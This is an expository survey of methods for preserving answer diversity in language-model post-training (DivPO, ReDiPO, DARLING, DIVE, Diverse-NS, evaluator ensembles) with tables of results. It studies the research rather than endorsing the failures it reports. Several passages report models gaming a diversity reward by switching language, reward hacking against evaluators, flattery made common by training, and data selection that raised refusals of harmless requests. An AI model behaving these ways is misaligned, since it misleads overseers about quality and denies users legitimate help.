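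On six mathematics benchmarks, adding the credit to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average first-attempt accuracy from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, raised accuracy from 51.7% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues also report that the number of solution modes on a separate task, Countdown, rose from 2.3 to 3.5 in one setting and from 2.1 to 3.2 in another. Training can therefore increase variety and improve first attempts when a program can check the answers.

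For open-ended requests, the reward has to combine variety with an uncertain judgement of quality. One method in *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies the two scores, so an unusual answer with a quality score of zero gets no reward. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) instead uses determinantal point processes to score the diversity of a whole group of answers. The score is the determinant of the group's similarity matrix, which is close to zero if any two answers are near-copies, however different the others are.

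Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, trained small models to play characters. They rewarded each answer for winning comparisons and for how far its embedding was from the centre of a small group of answers. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the answers fell into an average of 3.28 clusters before training, 1.98 after GRPO and 2.27 after training with their method. Without the diversity reward, their method produced 1.84 clusters but scored higher for general answer quality (2.81, against 2.60 with the reward). The diversity reward therefore recovered only part of the lost variety and lowered the quality score.

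Cao and colleagues' diversity reward also depends on the answers already differing. They rescale the distances in each group so that the answer nearest the centre gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. Rescaling alone would give a trivial difference the full reward, so they set the reward to zero for every answer in a group that is too uniform. As a result, a model that gives nearly the same answer each time gets no diversity reward for moving away from it.

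## What can be done when the sampled answers are already alike?

Every selection rule so far chooses among answers already sampled, so it can't pick an idea that is missing from the pool. If an instruct model gives a certain good idea once in 1,000 answers, a pool of 16 answers contains it 1.6% of the time, and a pool of 100 only 9.5% of the time. If the base model gives the same idea once in 20 answers, a pool of 16 from the base model contains it 56% of the time.

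In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked Qwen3-4B ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground. It described a translucent child spirit each time, with names such as Hollow Echo and Glimmermaw. Choosing the rarest answer from that pool of ten would achieve little, so their method, ReDiPO, adds answers from the base model to the pool.

### How ReDiPO builds its pairs

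The method changes only the training data. It has seven steps.

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the instruct model.
2. Have the instruct model rewrite each base answer in its own style, keeping the topic, stance and facts.
3. Remove answers that a judge model labels unsafe.
4. Score the rest with a Skywork reward model, and remove those below 85% of the instruct model's average score for that prompt. Drop the prompt if fewer than ten answers remain, or fewer than two from the base model.
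5. Compute the marginal diversity of each remaining answer.
6. List the pairs whose scores differ by at most 6 points and mark the answer with more marginal diversity as chosen. Keep the quarter of each prompt's pairs with the largest diversity gap, and limit how many pairs one answer can enter.
7. Train the instruct model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

Marginal diversity is one minus an answer's highest embedding similarity to any other answer in the pool:

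$$D(y_i) = 1 - \max_{j \ne i}\, \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

An answer's marginal diversity depends on how similar it is to its closest neighbour, which is slightly different from how rare it is. If a pool contains three nearly identical answers about boxing, with similarities of 0.98, each scores 0.02. A single answer about judo whose closest neighbour has a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.30, so it becomes the chosen answer in a pair with any of the three. But if the pool contains two nearly identical judo answers, both score 0.02, even though judo is still rarer than boxing.

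Without the rewriting, DPO could learn to imitate the base model's style instead of its ideas. The quality filter removed between 48% and 59% of the answers that had passed the safety check, depending on the model. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, only 1,925 prompts remained of about 5,500 from Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions. The 85% rule has a flaw, because reward scores can be negative. If the average were −4, the cut-off would be −3.4, which is higher than the average.

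The 6-point limit allows larger quality differences than "near-equal reward" suggests. If the gap is read as log-odds, an answer that scores 6 points higher would win 99.75% of comparisons, so a clearly worse answer could be labeled as the preferred one in a pair because it is unusual. With a stricter limit of 1 point, OLMo-3-7B still kept nearly three-quarters of its gain in variety.

### Results on three models

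Samuel and colleagues tested the models on 100 NoveltyBench prompts that were not in the training data. The table shows distinct_k for samples of ten answers. The third row gives the average result for three system prompts that asked the untrained instruct model for uncommon or original answers.

| | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.78 | 8.17 | 8.79 |
| Instruct model | 2.56 | 5.57 | 5.16 |
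| Instruct model, asked for unusual answers | 3.75 | 6.34 | 5.21 |
| DPO | 2.56 | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| DivPO | 2.57 | 5.23 | 4.97 |
| ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.43 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO closed between 55% and 72% of the gap between the instruct and base models. The gains are far larger than the 95% confidence intervals, which are about half an answer either way. But every result comes from a single run, so those intervals don't include variation between training runs. All three models are also small, and training adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

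When asked for a style of combat sport, LLaMA-3.1-8B named boxing in eight of ten sample answers before training, in all ten after DPO and in eight after DivPO. After ReDiPO it named boxing four times, and wrestling, karate, judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu in the other six answers. Of those four sports, only wrestling appeared in neither the original model's answers nor DivPO's, so in this case ReDiPO mostly made rare answers more common. For the monster prompt, Samuel and colleagues count ten different types of monster after ReDiPO, but seven of the ten names still contain "Glimmer" or "Gloom", so the instruct model's tendency to use such names remained.

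The extra variety came with some loss of quality. On the instruction-following test IFEval, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 0.743 to 0.684, about two standard errors. DPO and DivPO lowered it further, to 0.645 and 0.604. Qwen3-4B's grade on MT-Bench fell from 7.45 to 7.04, while the other two models' grades rose slightly. Samuel and colleagues also report that ReDiPO made the models comply with fewer of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, though these reductions are within the margin of error. LLaMA-3.1-8B did comply with clearly fewer requests after ReDiPO (19.2%) than after DPO (36.7%).

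### What produces the gain

The researchers removed one part of the pipeline at a time on OLMo-3-7B. With randomly selected pairs, distinct_k was 5.76, close to the instruct model's 5.57. Without rewriting, it was 6.64. It stayed at about 7.2 without the quality filter or the limit on score differences. They conclude that these last two parts protect quality, but the evidence is weak. The MT-Bench grade was 6.71 without the filter and 6.89 without the limit, compared with 6.96 or 7.05 for the complete method (two of their tables differ). Each grade has a margin of error of about 0.35.

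The random pairs are a weaker test of the added answers than they appear. If the labels were random too, the chosen and rejected answers followed the same distribution. By the formula Pan and colleagues derived, DPO's optimum is then the model it started from, whatever the pool contains. The result shows that the preference labels matter, but not how much the base model's answers add. Measuring that would require selecting by marginal diversity from the instruct model's answers alone, which was not among the experiments.

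Training a model on its own samples can sometimes be enough to increase variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, a reinforcement learning method that multiplies each answer's quality reward by the share of other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. Trained this way on only its own samples, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct went from 2.95 to 4.26 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rose only from 5.28 to 5.49.

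It is also unclear how faithfully the rewriting step preserves the base model's ideas. One of the ReDiPO researchers checked 30 rewritten answers per model. The rewrites kept the topic at least partly in 93.3% of cases for OLMo-3-7B, 86.7% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 70% for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen, they kept it fully in only half. Samuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to base answers that were empty or incoherent.

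They also compared ReDiPO with DDPO, which gives more weight to pairs whose chosen answer is unusual. They trained Qwen3-4B with each method on the same 5,500 creative-writing prompts.

| | Instruct model | DDPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| distinct_k, k = 10 | 2.56 | 6.83 | 5.88 |
| MT-Bench grade | 7.45 | 5.29 | 7.38 |
| IFEval accuracy | 81.7% | 56.6% | 81.7% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 4.2% | 29.6% | 7.5% |

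DDPO's answers were more varied but much worse in quality and safety. This may be due to the data rather than the weighting, because DDPO learned from stories by Reddit users while ReDiPO learned from filtered model answers. Training on the Reddit stories without the weights would show which was responsible.

### Does DivPO increase variety?

DivPO raised variety well above the original model's level in two of its creators' experiments, but not in the ReDiPO comparison. The results differ less among tests that used varied prompts and the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

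| Test | Measure | Original model | Trained for quality alone | DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, ρ = 40% | Different words in 32 answers | 1,393 | 995 (DPO) | 1,455 |
| Li and colleagues | Distinct answers, NoveltyBench | 5.28 | 2.08 (GRPO) | 4.34 |
| Samuel and colleagues | Distinct answers, NoveltyBench | 5.16 | 3.67 (DPO) | 4.97 |

In all three, DivPO left the model more varied than training for quality alone did, but never much more varied than it was at the start. The middle row is especially informative because three of DivPO's creators worked on that paper, and it used the same kind of WildChat prompts as their original chat experiment. DivPO therefore seems to prevent much of the usual loss of variety on this model. The results for the other two models in the ReDiPO study don't help confirm this, because DPO barely reduced their variety.

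The large gains above the starting level came from the persona and keyword experiments, where Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of request and counted different names or words. NoveltyBench instead tests whether variety carries over to unfamiliar requests, and counts differences in meaning. In Li and colleagues' experiment, DivPO raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 93.9% to 94.1%, but the number of distinct answers fell.

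The implementations also differed. Lanchantin and colleagues scored 32 to 100 answers from an instruct model with ArmoRM and took one pair per prompt. Samuel and colleagues used a Skywork reward model and kept the pairs that ranked highest on negative log-probability per token. Their description omits the value of the threshold ρ and whether the candidates included the base model's answers. If those answers were included, a lack of varied answers can't explain why DivPO failed.

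*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a more favourable result on Qwen3-8B. DivPO raised the average embedding distance between answers to NoveltyBench prompts from 0.224 to 0.380, averaged over three training seeds. But the researchers were testing their own method, MoDA, which trains a model to answer differently under numbered roles such as "You are role 3". They say they evaluated all methods with these role prompts, but also say they sampled the untrained baseline without them.

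If only DivPO received the roles, the prompts could explain much of its lead. The paper reports that MoDA's embedding diversity was 77% higher than the untrained model's when that model was given role prompts. If the 77% refers to the average over the four diversity tests, the untrained model with role prompts would score about 0.24, which is much closer to DivPO's 0.27 than to the 0.16 listed for the untrained model.

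An experiment that crosses two pools of answers with several selection rules could separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the rule. One pool would contain only instruct answers, and the other, of the same size, would also include rewritten base answers. From each pool, the researchers would select pairs by top score, by DivPO at several values of ρ, and by marginal diversity. They would repeat each run with several seeds and count different words and distinct answers of acceptable quality. If missing answers are the main problem, both diversity rules should do much better with the mixed pool. If ReDiPO's advantage comes from its selection rule, it should beat DivPO even with instruct answers alone.

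### Keeping answers from earlier rounds

When a developer repeats sampling and training, answers from earlier rounds are another source of variety. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) uses them for mathematics problems. In each of up to six rounds, it samples 10 or 50 solutions per problem and sorts them by whether the final answer is correct. It then adds the solutions from all earlier rounds and uses the solutions' embeddings to find and remove extreme outliers.

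A greedy procedure picks up to five correct and five incorrect solutions from those that remain. It starts with a random solution and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the diversity of the set. DPO then trains the model with the correct solutions as the chosen answers and the incorrect ones as the rejected answers. An added term directly raises the probability of the chosen answers.

The table compares this method with ordinary repeated training for Mistral-7B, using the best of six rounds for each. The diversity figures are for correct solutions.

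| Problems | Method | New samples per round | Distinct runs of words | Embedding diversity | Solved on first attempt | Solved within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 10 | 0.345 | 0.111 | 70.4% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 50 | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K | DIVE | 10 | 0.397 | 0.132 | 70.7% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K | DIVE | 50 | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
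| MATH | Ordinary | 10 | 0.647 | 0.247 | 17.6% | 58.0% |
| MATH | Ordinary | 50 | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH | DIVE | 10 | 0.665 | 0.254 | 18.8% | 61.0% |
| MATH | DIVE | 50 | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Sampling more solutions lowered variety under ordinary training but raised it under DIVE, so a larger pool increases variety only if the developer selects for it. First-attempt accuracy stayed about the same. The added variety didn't reliably help the model solve more problems in 50 attempts, and on MATH, with 50 sampled solutions per round, the model solved slightly fewer.

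Reusing old solutions also worked better than drawing more new ones. Qin and colleagues compared two ways of growing the pool from 10 solutions per problem in the first round to 60 in the sixth. Sampling a new pool each round took 210 samples per problem in total, while keeping the old solutions and adding to them took 60 and gave more variety. The saved pool still contained some solutions that the model seldom generated by the later rounds.

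DIVE can preserve variety from the first round onward, but it can't recover what the model lost before then. Its outlier filter would also be riskier for stories than for mathematics, because it could discard a story for being original. In mathematics, a program can check that an unusual solution has the right answer.

### Sampling more varied answers from the same model

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make the sampled answers more varied. At temperature T, each next-token probability p is replaced with p^(1/T), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, these become 79%, 17% and 4%, and the chance that a pool of 16 answers contains the rarest one rises from 15% to 47%.

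In longer answers, a high temperature also makes mistakes more likely at every token. Li and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 for Llama models before training and after ordinary reinforcement learning, but neither version matched DARLING's combination of quality and variety. The added mistakes matter less when building a pool than when answering users, because the developer can discard the failed answers and only has to generate more samples.

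*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) separates choosing an idea from writing the answer. The model first states an intent and then writes an answer that follows it, and each step has its own temperature. A developer can therefore vary the ideas widely while keeping the wording under control. Combining this method with DPO gave a higher average reward than DPO alone at every level of diversity tested.

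Asking for several answers in one request can also increase variety. If a model asked to name a sport answers boxing 90% of the time, five separate requests will all return boxing 59% of the time. A single request for five different sports should return five, because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context. Zhang and colleagues report that in-context regeneration, in which the model is given its earlier answers and generates another, can produce variety that separate samples lack. A developer could split such a list into individual answers and pair each with the original prompt, so that DPO trains the model to give the less common ones without being asked for a list. The answers would still need the same quality checks, since the later items may be poor.

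The remaining options change the model before sampling. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) copy the pretrained weights back into selected layers of a finished model, a method that needs no further training. They report more varied output with little loss of quality in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The resulting model could supply a varied pool of answers for training, but they tested only its own output, not a model trained on that output.

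*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead tests continued pretraining before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning directly from the instruct model raised the average diversity reward by only 18.3%, the smallest gain of any trained version. The researchers' explanation is that continued pretraining widens the range of stories the model can sample, which gives the later training more to reinforce.

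## Do diversity-preserving schemes correct the evaluator's blind spots?

DivPO, ReDiPO and similar schemes still rely on the evaluator's scores to decide which answers are good enough to prefer. They make some of the evaluator's errors harmless, leave others in place and can make a few worse.

### What a threshold does to the evaluator's errors

A threshold accepts every answer above a certain score, so small differences among those answers no longer affect which one is chosen. In the earlier example, C wins 83% of pools of eight because it scores 0.01 higher than B and 0.02 higher than A. If the developer instead picks at random from all answers above 0.7, the three keep their original shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. This corrects the evaluator's ranking if users value the three answers equally.

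A fixed threshold also limits the damage from severe overrating. Top-score selection would pick an answer scored 10 points too high, whereas a random pick chooses from the many answers that pass the threshold. DivPO lacks this protection because its threshold depends on the range of scores in the pool. Suppose the lighthouse pool, with scores of 8.1, 7.9, 7.8 and 4.0, also contained a bad line scored 18. With ρ = 20%, the high group would start at 15.2, and only the bad line would qualify.

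A threshold helps good answers much less when the evaluator underrates them. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and original answers, which are rare, score one standard deviation lower than they deserve. If the top 2% of all answers pass, only 0.1% of the original ones do. If the top 20% pass, 3.3% of the original ones do, and if half pass, 16% do. Lowering the threshold reduces the disadvantage but doesn't remove it, and admits more bad answers. DivPO rejects the most common answer in the low-scoring group instead of the lowest-scored one, so an original answer with a low score is less likely to be the rejected one. But training still doesn't directly make such answers more common.

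Choosing rare answers can also favour flawed ones that pass the threshold. Suppose 50 answers pass, of which 45 are common and good, 3 are rare and good, and 2 are rare and flawed. Only 4% of the passing answers are flawed, but 40% of the rare ones are.

| Rule for the chosen answer | Common and good | Rare and good | Rare and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random among all 50 | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Random among the 5 rare ones | 0% | 60% | 40% |
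| Each rule for half of the prompts | 45% | 33% | 22% |

Over 10,000 such prompts, the developer would mark about 400 flawed answers as chosen under the random rule and about 4,000 under the rarity rule. Mixing the rules doesn't improve the trade-off, because the developer still gets two rare flawed answers for every three rare good ones, and only a better evaluator can change that ratio.

The increase from 4% to 40% follows from Bayes' rule:

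$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{rare}) = P(\text{flawed})\,\frac{P(\text{rare}\mid\text{flawed})}{P(\text{rare})}$$

Here, every flawed answer is rare, but only a tenth of all answers are, so choosing among the rare ones multiplies the flawed share by ten. If common answers are flawed more often than rare ones, the same rule reduces flaws. For example, if 20 of the 45 common answers flattered the user and none of the 5 rare ones did, a random pick would be flattering 40% of the time and a rare pick never would. A rarity rule therefore reduces bad habits the model already has, such as flattery that earlier training made common, but it increases unusual mistakes that the evaluator misses.

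### Evidence that selecting for variety lets in bad answers

The mathematics experiments with DIVE offer some evidence of this. Qin and colleagues report that their greedy procedure lowered accuracy when they selected for variety alone, although every chosen solution had the correct final answer. Checking the final answer can't detect a wrong or confused argument. The researchers suspect that the procedure picked low-quality outliers, so they added the filter described earlier, but they give no figures for the drop in accuracy and didn't inspect the chosen solutions to test their explanation.

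Li and colleagues observed bad answers more directly in an experiment with DARLING, the reinforcement learning method that rewards answers for differing in meaning. They replaced its classifier of meaning with a count of distinct four-word sequences. The resulting model solved fewer competition mathematics problems on the first attempt than a model trained with ordinary GRPO. It often earned the diversity reward by writing in another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. The fault was in the diversity measure, which can have blind spots just as the evaluator can.

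### Diversity measures that favour short answers

Length is one such blind spot. The ratio of different words to total words is 0.80 for a 50-word story with 40 different words and 0.65 for a 100-word story with 65, although the longer story uses more vocabulary. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) found that longer stories also tended to have lower entropy, the measure they used to select stories, and lower scores from ArmoRM, the reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used for DivPO. Other evaluators favored long answers in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, so the direction of the bias depends on the evaluator and the task.

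Their method, Diverse-NS, compares stories of nearly equal length. They asked a model for a five-sentence story containing three given words. They then told it that they disliked the story and asked for a rewrite with a different plot, different characters, a less standard opening and the same number of words. The rewrite became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one if the pair met four conditions:

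- The rewrite's ArmoRM score was at least the median for all first stories.
- It scored higher than the story it replaced.
- It had higher entropy.
- The two stories differed by at most five words in length.

They kept the 3,000 pairs with the largest gain in entropy out of 200,000 candidates per model and used them for DPO. The chosen stories were on average 1.4 words shorter than the rejected ones, compared with 49.9 words shorter under their implementation of DivPO. The DivPO figure probably overstates that method's bias toward short answers, because they also kept only the 3,000 DivPO pairs with the largest entropy gain. This filter isn't part of DivPO and favours short chosen answers even more. DivPO's probability measure can instead favour long answers, as described earlier.

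The table shows how many different values each model used when it invented 100 people, along with the quality and length of its stories.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: original | DivPO | Diverse-NS | OLMo-2-7B: original | DivPO | Diverse-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 65 | 61 | 69 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Cities | 33 | 31 | 42 | 31 | 30 | 27 |
| Occupations | 41 | 39 | 49 | 52 | 55 | 61 |
| ArmoRM score of stories | 0.1451 | 0.1495 | 0.1405 | 0.1435 | 0.1441 | 0.1464 |
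| Words per story | 123 | 111 | 139 | 74 | 62 | 84 |

Diverse-NS increased variety in most rows. Its training data contained only stories, so some of the effect carried over to a different task. The gains are modest, though, and with 100 people per model, a difference of a few names could be chance. OLMo-2-13B, a larger model trained on the smaller OLMo's pairs, also gained slightly, from 41 to 45 first names and from 35 to 39 cities. The paper claims that Diverse-NS raised the quality of Llama's stories above the original level, but its own results show a small drop.

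Although the pairs used to train Diverse-NS were matched for length, the model's stories became 13–17% longer after training, while DivPO's became 10–16% shorter. The main measure of variety within stories gives longer stories higher scores, so Deshpande and colleagues also ranked each story's word diversity against other stories with the same number of words, drawn from a collection of 800,000. On this measure, OLMo-2-7B still gained more diversity from Diverse-NS than from DivPO, but its quality, ranked the same way, fell slightly.

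### Varied wording and varied content

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) separates diversity of form, such as vocabulary and sentence patterns, from diversity of content, meaning what the sentences express. The three gift suggestions in the first section were worded differently but all recommended a kitchen knife. A selection rule that measures diversity by the words used would favour such a set, and DPO would then train the model to paraphrase.

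The DARLING experiment shows that the choice of diversity measure matters in training. On general requests, rewarding distinct four-word sequences gave about the same quality as rewarding differences in meaning, but produced much less varied answers on NoveltyBench. A developer who checked variety by counting distinct word sequences could easily miss this difference, because the training had optimised that same count.

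Measures of content judge diversity better than measures of wording, but they are not perfect. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) tested various measures on sets of short sentences about everyday situations, and those based on embeddings were consistently more accurate. Such tests are recent, and *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) notes that researchers had used embedding measures to compare language models without first testing whether they capture useful differences in content. Stories and arguments are also much more complex than short everyday sentences, and their embeddings may mostly reflect the subject.

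### Other traits that selection changes

A selection rule can change traits that the developer isn't measuring. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, studied this in supervised fine-tuning. They started with about 300,000 instructions and answers and trained Llama-3.1-8B on subsets containing 10% of the tokens. One rule selected at random, one by a quality score and one for coverage of different subjects. They also tested their own rule, which uses the quality score but penalises a subset if its mix of lengths, refusals and other traits differs from the full pool's.

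| | Random | Quality | Diversity | Quality with matched traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 67.9 | 71.6 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Harmful requests refused | 81.2% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 81.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 9.6% | 14.4% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| Sycophancy errors | 24.7% | 26.8% | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 184 | 207 | 189 | 190 |

The quality rule gave the best task score, but it also made the model wordier and about 50% more likely to refuse a harmless request, because it favored long answers and refusals. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the quality-based subset as in the pool, and answers with signs of refusal were 1.47 times as common. Under the diversity rule, these ratios were only 1.07 and 1.03. The model changed much less, but its task score also rose less.

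The differences are averages over three training runs, and the smaller ones may be noise. Zeng and colleagues also combine the changes into a drift index, but the individual rates are easier to interpret because the index's values don't fit its definition. The index measures each change in units of the variation between random runs, so the reported 0.36 for the quality rule would mean that every trait had changed by less than that variation.

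These results suggest that selecting for variety avoids some of the quality score's side effects, but the results concern variety across subjects rather than among answers to one prompt. The rule with matched traits kept nearly all of the quality rule's gain and avoided most of its side effects. Like the length limit in Diverse-NS, it requires the developer to list the traits in advance, so it can't correct a blind spot that nobody has noticed. It also preserves any faults already common in the pool.

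### Ensembles of evaluators

A developer can also try to improve the scores themselves by averaging several evaluators, known as an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the benefit as an effective number of judges. If J judges have errors of equal size with average correlation ρ (not DivPO's threshold), the error of their average score is as small as that of

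$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The ten judges in the earlier example, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, are worth 1.22 independent ones, and no number of such judges is worth more than 1.25.

They also bound the effect on selection. If the average score has error variance v, and the error's tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, the winner of a pool of K answers is overrated on average by at most

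$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

apart from any error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. For pools of eight and errors with a standard deviation of 1, this limit is 2.04 points for a single judge, 1.85 for ten judges with a correlation of 0.8, and 0.64 for ten independent judges.

Disagreement between judges is an unreliable warning sign, because it reflects only the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge gives a flattering answer a 9, its true quality may be 9, or it may be 6 with every judge overrating it by 3 points. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or a program that checks the answer. That evidence has errors too, and when every judge is compared with the same standard, the standard's error looks like one the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two standards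 with unrelated errors can separate the judges' shared error from the standards' own errors.

Experiments also show that ensembles help only partly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging reward models reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its evaluator. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but some failures remained because all the members made similar mistakes. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that on GSM8K the reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one, but late in training the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

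### Requiring evaluators to agree

A stricter approach is to keep only the answers that every evaluator passes. In the example with three rare good answers and two rare flawed ones, suppose a second evaluator passes 90% of the good answers and 30% of the flawed ones. The flawed share then falls from 40% to 18%. If the second evaluator has the same blind spot as the first, the share stays at 40%. If it catches the flaws equally well but underrates unusual answers, passing only 40% of the good ones, the flawed share falls only to 33% and the filter discards 60% of the rare good answers.

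Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, tested selecting answers by evaluator agreement, using a method called DMAPO. They sampled four answers per prompt from Mistral-7B-Instruct and had three copies of Qwen3-8B score them from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 points. They labelled an answer desirable if all three scores were at least 7 and undesirable if all were at most 4, provided the variance of the scores was below 2.5. Of 54,236 answers, 1,871 (3.45%) qualified. They trained the model with KTO, which uses individually labelled answers instead of pairs.

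The trained model scored 7.50 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.41 before training and 7.18 when a single evaluator selected the same number of answers. GPT-4o, which had no part in the selection, chose its answers over those of a SimPO-trained model in 50% of comparisons and chose the SimPO-trained model's in 27%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80.

Agreement did not noticeably narrow the range of topics. The selected answers covered 184 of 200 topic clusters, compared with 187 for a random subset of the same size. Their wording was slightly more repetitive. These figures describe the training data, including the undesirable answers, and mostly reflect how varied the prompts were. They don't show whether good but unusual answers to the same prompt were kept. Yao and colleagues also didn't measure how varied the trained model's answers were.

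By design, the method discards answers on which its evaluators disagree. It discards a thorough answer that scores 9 for helpfulness, 9 for accuracy and 5 for conciseness. It also discards one that scores 10, 7 and 7, because the variance is 3, even though each score is high enough to pass on its own. With this method, Mistral's grade on mathematics questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator may have penalised long derivations, but this is uncertain because the data contained few mathematics prompts and ordinary DPO lowered the grade even more.

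Yao and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't guarantee correctness. Their three evaluators are the same model with different instructions, so they probably share many errors. When the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini instead, the overlap with the original selection was only 71–75%, although the trained models did almost as well. The choice of evaluator therefore partly determines which good answers are selected, even if it has little effect on the average benchmark score.

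### When groups of people disagree

If the evaluators represent people with different tastes, requiring them to agree systematically removes contested answers. In the earlier voting example, 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Suppose each group approves of its top two. Y is the only answer both groups approve of, so a rule that requires agreement discards X, the majority's favourite.

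A developer could instead give each group its own evaluator and use each one in proportion to the group's size. The result then depends on how the developer forms the pairs. Pairing each group's best answer with its worst gives X over Z in 60% of pairs and Y over X in 40%. Y is never the worse answer in a pair, so in a model with one adjustable number per answer, unlimited DPO training would still put all the probability on Y.

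In direct comparisons of the two favourites, people prefer X to Y 60% of the time. DPO then has a finite optimum, but with β = 0.1 it multiplies the ratio of X's probability to Y's by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If X and Y were equally likely before training, Y would end with less than 2% of their combined probability, although 40% of people prefer it.

A safer choice is to pair each favourite with an answer that both groups dislike. No pair then marks X or Y as worse than the other, although the one chosen more often may still gain faster. This requires the developer to know which groups exist and to collect enough ratings from each. A small group's evaluator will usually have larger errors.

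The reason people disagree also matters. If one group prefers an answer because it repeats a common misconception, giving that group its own evaluator would preserve the mistake. Requiring evaluators to agree is reasonable for factual accuracy, provided they can recognise errors. On matters of taste, or moral questions on which reasonable people differ, requiring agreement removes the variety the developer is trying to keep.
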